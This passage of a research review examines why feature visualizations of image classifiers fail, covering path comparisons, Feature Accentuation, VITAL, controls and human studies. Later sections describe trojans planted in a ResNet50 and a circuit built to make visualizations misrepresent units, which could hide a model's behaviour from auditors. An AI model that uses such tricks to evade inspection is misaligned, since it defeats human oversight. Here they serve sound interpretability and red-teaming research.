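Here ρ_picture is the average correlation between the pictures and photographs of the same class, ρ_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_different is the average between photographs of different classes. A cat picture scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

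The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, they repeated the photograph comparisons with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, a set with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other much more than the optimized pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between sets of photographs therefore can't explain the optimized pictures' low score.

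The experiment shows that the optimized pictures reach the class logit by an unusual route, but not that the activations on that route are too large. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling every activation in a layer would leave it unchanged. A photograph of a pizza also scores about 0 against images of cats, even though its activations are within the natural range.

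The optimized pictures also start outside the natural range, because the search begins with random noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell photographs from pictures taken at many stages of the optimization, and it was right 99.5% of the time. Stopping earlier therefore wouldn't make the pictures natural.

GoogLeNet is a larger problem for the hypothesis, because the standard method produces some of its most readable pictures on this network even though the network processes them abnormally. Unnatural activations therefore aren't enough to make a picture unreadable. They could still explain why the method fails on newer networks if those networks process optimized pictures even less naturally, or respond to unnatural activations in a less orderly way. Running the same comparison on VGG, ResNet50 and a ViT would show whether pictures become less readable as their processing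 diverges from that of natural images.

Geirhos and colleagues found a hint that people can interpret a unit more easily from optimized pictures when its response is close to linear. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started from the photographs that activated each unit most and optimized them further. They measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which is small when the response is nearly linear. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). When a response is nearly linear, going slightly beyond the photographs continues the trend found among them. But a measure of linearity over the whole optimization path showed no such relationship, and they consider the evidence very preliminary.

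### Starting from a photograph

One way to keep the activations natural is to start with a photograph and limit how far they can drift. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), the goal is

x* = argmax { L(τ(x)) − λ ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖ }

where x₀ is the photograph, τ is a random transformation, and f gives the activations of an early layer. Both images go through the same transformation, so a shift alone adds nothing to the penalty. Each step averages the objective over 16 transformations.

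The penalty subtracts λ from the objective for every unit of distance in the chosen layer, so the optimizer stops when no further change would raise the response by more than λ per unit. The photograph hardly changes when λ is very large, and setting λ to 0 removes the limit on how far the optimizer can go.

The penalty's effect also depends on which layer it is applied to. A penalty on the pixels still allowed faint patterns all over the image, because these patterns change each pixel only slightly. They change the responses of edge detectors much more, so a penalty in an early layer discourages them. A penalty in a very deep layer constrained the images too little, and they became distorted.

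The researchers repeated the path comparison in GoogLeNet with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes. They optimized each photograph for 100 steps towards its own class, using five penalty strengths (λ) from 0 to 10. Without a penalty, the activations drifted away from those of photographs and towards those of ordinary feature visualizations, so starting from a photograph is not enough by itself. A moderate penalty kept the activations much closer to those of photographs. A strong penalty worked well in the early layers but less well in the later ones.

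With a suitable λ, the optimized images resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled each other. The researchers call these images "super-natural", but an image can achieve this without being more realistic than a photograph. Suppose the activations of each photograph are a class average plus an independent deviation, and two photographs have a correlation of 0.25. The class average would then have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with each photograph, so an image can get a very high score just by moving closer to the average.

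A natural path doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. When the researchers optimized a photograph of an iguana for the logits it inhibited most, the image gained features of other objects, such as a school bus, that the network hadn't detected in the original. They therefore add a mask that hides areas unrelated to the target. In a test on 50 inner units of GoogLeNet, people predicted which of two image crops would activate a unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with photographs that strongly activated the unit, and 50.3% with no explanation. The gap between the accentuated images and the photographs is half the reported standard error, so it is weak evidence that accentuated images help more.

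These results show that a penalty on drift can restore a natural path. They provide little evidence about why newer networks fail, because the path comparison used a network that already gave readable pictures from noise. The photograph also supplies most of the finished image, including a recognizable object.

### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximizing them

Görgün and colleagues dropped maximization altogether. Their method, VITAL, looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a class, the objective doesn't contain the logit at all. It works as follows:

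1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the small patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.
2. Run the references through the network. For every channel in a few chosen layers, sort each reference's activations from lowest to highest.
3. Average the sorted lists, so that the lowest values are averaged together, then the second lowest, and so on. The result is a profile of how strongly the channel usually responds and over how much of the image.
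4. Run the current picture through the network, sort its activations in the same way, and compare each one with the profile value of the same rank.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences, and repeat from step 4.

For one channel with P positions, the quantity to minimize is

(1/P) Σ (a₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)², summed over k from 1 to P

where a₍ₖ₎ is the picture's k-th lowest activation and r₍ₖ₎ is the corresponding value in the profile. VITAL averages this over the channels of a layer and adds the layers together.

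Suppose a channel that detects dog noses has only four positions, and its profile from the references is (0, 0, 1, 6), because a photograph usually contains one nose. A picture full of noses might give (6, 7, 7, 8). The loss is then (36 + 49 + 36 + 4)/4 = 31.25, and the optimizer lowers all four values, three of them nearly to zero. The loss penalizes both excessive activations and repeated motifs, which is an advantage over MACO's fixed frequency spectrum. But sorting discards the positions, so VITAL has little control over the layout of an object.

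VITAL needs one more step when the target is an inner neuron. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so channels that detect grass may be active in the references for a neuron that responds to beaks, and VITAL would then put grass in the picture. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the target neuron before sorting. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target neuron's activation back through the network and divides it among earlier units according to how much each contributed. Grass activations that contributed nothing therefore get a weight near zero.

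The next table shows VITAL's scores for class pictures. FID uses features from ResNet50 for all five networks.

| Network | VITAL, own network | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP | VITAL, FID | MACO, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 59 | 361 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 99.97% | 63.5% | 65.7% | 89 | 370 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 58.7% | 70.6% | 79 | 419 |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% | 68.2% | 64.8% | 128 | 372 |
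| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 174 | 281 |

CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures almost as often as photographs for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-base, and slightly more often for ViT-L-16. For DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32, it recognized them less often than photographs, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The FID scores are less informative because VITAL directly matches the activations of real photographs, and for ResNet50 it does so in the same network that supplies the features for FID.

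VITAL also activated the 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 more strongly than MACO did, even though it doesn't maximize their activation. Its pictures gave a higher response than a top photograph in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 26% for MACO. In this experiment, the clearer pictures had the higher responses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures from inner neurons fail because the response is too high.

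### Do people understand VITAL's pictures?

Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on 58 people in three tasks:

- Participants saw a class name and rated how well each method's picture matched it, from 1 to 5, for ten classes.
- They saw the image patches that activated an inner neuron most and rated how well each picture matched them, for ten neurons.
- They saw a picture with no other information and described it in a word or a short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

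VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO and DeepInversion, another method for generating class pictures. Its lowest-scoring 5% of pictures scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

The third task is the most convincing because participants had only the picture to judge from. The second task favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from the activations of patches like the ones participants saw.

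A separate study asked 42 people to predict which of two images would activate a unit of ResNet50 more. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95% of the time with pictures from VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier. For four classes, the rates were 100%, 93% and 90%. Görgün and colleagues don't report a group that saw no pictures, so the scores may be high because the questions were easy.

VITAL still has trouble with complex scenes, such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner. On ViT-L-32, it failed to show some classes clearly, including scorpions and water snakes.

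### What the reference photographs contribute

VITAL's success doesn't show that leaving the natural range was the problem, because the reference images also give the optimizer information about what the class looks like. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references for ResNet50, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. The references therefore affect how recognizable a picture is to an outside viewer far more than how the network classifies it.

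Relevance weighting gives another sign of this. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture went from a more complete mushroom to only the cap and the colour of the spore print, which suggests that the network relies on little else. They acknowledge a trade-off between making a picture easy for people to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

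DeepInversion imports less information about the class. It raises the logit while keeping each channel's mean and variance near their averages over the whole training set. On ResNet50, CLIP recognized 29.9% of DeepInversion's pictures, compared with 12.9% of MACO's. On DenseNet121, the rates were 10.0% and 9.3%. When DeepInversion generated ResNet50 pictures one at a time instead of in batches of 64, its rate fell to 4.7%. Keeping activations near natural averages can evidently help, but the benefit depends heavily on the network and the settings.

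A cleaner test would keep the original target and limit every inner unit to the range it covers on photographs of all classes:

x* = argmax { L(x) − μ Σ [ max(0, aᵢ(x) − hᵢ)² + max(0, lᵢ − aᵢ(x))² ] }

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, hᵢ and lᵢ are its highest and lowest values on the photographs, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The limits contain almost no information about any particular class, so if the penalty made the pictures from ResNet50 and a ViT clear, activations beyond the natural range would be a cause of the failure.

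If the pictures stayed noisy, unnatural combinations of ordinary activations could still be the cause. To test that, one could use VITAL's sorted profiles with references from all classes and add the class logit to the objective. In a preliminary trial, Görgün and colleagues found that references chosen regardless of class gave incoherent pictures, but VITAL's objective had no logit to specify the class. With the logit included, clear pictures would point to the unnatural combinations, while poor ones would suggest that much of VITAL's clarity comes from the photographs of the class.

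## If a repair gives clear images, has the cause been found?

VITAL's pictures are clear, but some of that clarity may come from its reference photographs. Much of the evidence for the proposed causes is open to the same doubt. Researchers add a constraint aimed at a suspected cause, and the pictures improve. The improvement confirms that cause only if the constraint would probably have failed had the cause been something else.

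Searching only a collection of clear photographs for the one that activates a unit most gives a clear image for any network, even an untrained one. That result does not help explain why an unrestricted search produces noise. Similarly, suppose a constraint would give clear images with probability 0.95 if the suspected cause is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. Someone who gave that cause a 20% chance beforehand should raise it only to 21% after seeing clear images.

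### How a constraint can improve a picture by itself

Milder constraints can have a similar effect. Suppose the unit's response is linear, g·x, and a penalty keeps the image x close to natural images, which have average m and covariance C:

x* = argmax { g·x − (λ/2)(x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m) }

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x* = m + (1/λ) C g

The term m doesn't depend on the unit. If the natural images all come from one class, m adds the colours and rough layout of that class. The other term, Cg, is the gradient g multiplied by C. Natural images vary much more at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, so Cg is smooth even when g is pure noise. The picture therefore improves even though the gradient is as noisy as before.

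Under the same constraint, m cancels and the pictures for two units differ by C(g₁ − g₂)/λ. If people can match such pictures to the right units, the information must come from the network. This comparison doesn't work for VITAL, because it uses different reference images for each target.

Adversarial training avoids this problem because it changes the network and adds no structure to the image. But it may act on several suspected causes at once. It suppresses non-robust features, and it may reduce overlap between features and keep activations closer to their natural range. Clearer images from a robust network therefore don't show which of these changes mattered.

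### Controls that would separate the two

One control is to run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy has learned nothing about dogs, so a recognizable dog must come from the constraint. The copy should still score above zero, because random filters respond to edges and colours, and matching their activations to those of dog photographs could reproduce some fur. The comparison therefore depends on the gap between the two networks' scores. If CLIP recognized 65% of the pictures from the trained network and 60% from the untrained one, the constraint would account for most of the result. Muzellec and colleagues used an untrained ResNet50 as a similar control in their study of gradients and found that its gradient noise came from the architecture.

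For methods that use reference photographs, another control is to take the references from the wrong class, for example by maximizing the "tabby cat" logit while matching activations to photographs of dogs. If the result showed a dog, the references would be determining the content, whereas any cat features would have to come from the network. Görgün and colleagues ran a partial version of this control by mixing images from other classes into VITAL's references, which made the generated images much harder for CLIP to recognize.

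A third control is to alter the network so that the right answer is known in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a ResNet50 in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a class, by fine-tuning the network on some altered or relabelled images. The network then classified photographs with a smiley emoji pasted into them as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers were styles applied to the whole image, such as jellybeans, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

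Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to make pictures intended to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Pictures made with Fourier parameterization were among the least helpful. Pictures of the same class logits were among the most helpful when parameterized by a small network that generates the image. Two methods that used a much larger image generator also did well. But people picked the right trigger no more than half the time on average with any method, and no method worked for the style triggers.

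A stronger prior can therefore reveal something the network learned, but it can also add structure that didn't come from the network. The test is a little unfair to the unsuccessful methods, because the altered "bullfrog" logit still responds to bullfrogs, and an accurate image might show a bullfrog without the emoji. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary features may be harder to find. People did better and more consistently than CLIP in this test, which is a reason for caution about CLIP scores in other studies.

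These controls test whether a picture shows what the network learned, not why the unconstrained picture failed. Connecting a repair to a cause also requires measuring the cause. For example, if activations beyond the natural range spoil the pictures, penalizing them should help most in the networks where activations exceed that range the most, and a penalty of similar strength on something else should help less.

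### Clear pictures of the wrong thing

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a picture can be clear and still misrepresent its unit. They built a fooling circuit into GoogLeNet, using an existing unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized picture or any intermediate stage of one. Three more units combine these signals:

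B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any response of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. If k = 100, D = 3 and F = 20, then A is 20 for a photograph and 3 for an optimized picture. Unit A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut.

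Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit to rearrange the pictures of the whole last layer, and could also make a unit's picture show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. On NINCO, the set of photographs with no ImageNet classes, the altered network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.6% of images.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a version that needs no classifier. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added filters with such a negative bias that no photograph in their tests activated them. The extra filters switch on only when a unit responds more strongly than it does to photographs, and then steer the picture. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly the same picture, while accuracy did not change. Starting the search from a photograph didn't prevent this. The researchers acknowledge that stopping the search below a chosen activation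 might defeat this trick, though someone could then design a new one.

These exact circuits are not a concern in ordinary training. They matter most if a company wants to hide a model's behaviour from an outside auditor. They are also a demanding test for a repair, because a faithful method should recover the feathers. A method might recover them if its pictures look enough like photographs to pass the classifier.

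A picture can mislead even if it looks natural and the network processes it like a natural image. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training images always show cows on grass. A strong image prior could easily produce a realistic picture of cows on grass for this unit. The picture would pass their comparison of processing paths, although the unit does not respond to the cows.

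### What the best image reveals about a unit

The limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved on predicting a unit from its extremes doesn't depend on anyone tampering with a network. Let f(x) be a unit's response to image x, with pixel values and responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let D now stand for any rule that predicts every response from the two extreme images and their responses, f_min and f_max. For every f and every D, there is a function f′ with the same extremes for which

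max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Always guessing the midpoint of the range guarantees an error no larger than this, so in the worst case, having the two images is no better than knowing only the range.

The result still holds if the observer knows that f is a neural network, is made of linear pieces, or only rises or only falls as the pixel values increase. In all these cases, the observer can't even be sure whether a new image gives a response closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing a low enough limit on how fast the response can change may help with that easier question. The extremes determine the function completely only in very simple cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

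However, the theorem concerns the worst image as well as the worst function, so a rule could fail on one strange image, be right about nearly every photograph, and still satisfy the inequality.

The theorem also doesn't rule out useful constraints. If the search is limited to images of a fixed length ρ, as Erhan and colleagues did, it can fully recover a linear unit f(x) = w·x + b. The image with the highest response points exactly along w, and the difference between the highest and lowest responses, f_max − f_min = 2ρ‖w‖, gives the length of w. The average of those two responses is b. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization can help in this way for linear functions.

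The theorem can't explain why newer models fail, because it applies to GoogLeNet as much as to a ViT and assumes the search has already succeeded. It also extends to photographs, since two units can share their top ten photographs and still respond differently to other images.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well optimized pictures help people predict what activates channels of GoogLeNet. Participants used reference images to choose which of two new photographs would activate a channel more, the task that Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated on nine networks. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures as references and 92% with photographs. Without references, accuracy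 was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When they answered correctly, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for an optimized picture and 73% for a photograph. Borowski and colleagues had made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the two ends of the channel's range.

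Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because a participant can answer correctly by matching a shared background, such as grass. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim on GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

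Fifty crowd workers completed the task with each kind of reference, and the two first authors completed it with all of them.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All the references helped crowd workers a little, and optimized pictures helped no more than the others. Always picking the copy whose square covers the plainer area, without considering the channel, gave the right answer 63% of the time. The photographs lost their advantage in this test, perhaps because both copies show the same scene, so the background is no longer a clue. If optimized pictures isolated causes better, they should have gained an advantage, but they didn't. The square patches were coarse, though, and some channels may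 respond to details too small for such a test to separate.

Zimmermann and colleagues' later study of nine models included a harder version of the first task, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. They chose the new photographs from slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimized pictures. It also dropped sharply when the references were photographs, so neither kind of example gives people a broad understanding of a unit.

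There is less evidence on ViTs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their two ViTs with photographs only. Fel and colleagues' online study used optimized pictures from a ViT in a task much like the one with covered squares. No group in that study saw photographs as examples, so it can't show which kind of example is better for a ViT.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Researchers who build these methods can reasonably reply that a picture only has to suggest a hypothesis that other tests can check. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself and should be combined with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. For example, if a classifier's picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, researchers can show the classifier photographs of dumbbells lying on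 the floor and see whether the dumbbell logit falls.

SNAFUE, one of the better methods in the trojan experiment, includes this check. It first optimizes artificial patches that push the network towards a class. It then looks for natural image patches that produce similar activations, pastes them into photographs, and keeps the ones that most often change the network's answer. The artificial patches only guide the search, and a person sees real images that have already passed a test.

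This reply works best when the pictures are at least partly readable. A wrong picture does little harm if the next test exposes the error, but a picture of pure noise gives researchers nothing to test. The tests also cover only what the picture suggests. If a unit responds to both cats and cars and its picture shows a cat, tests with cat photographs will succeed but miss the response to cars.
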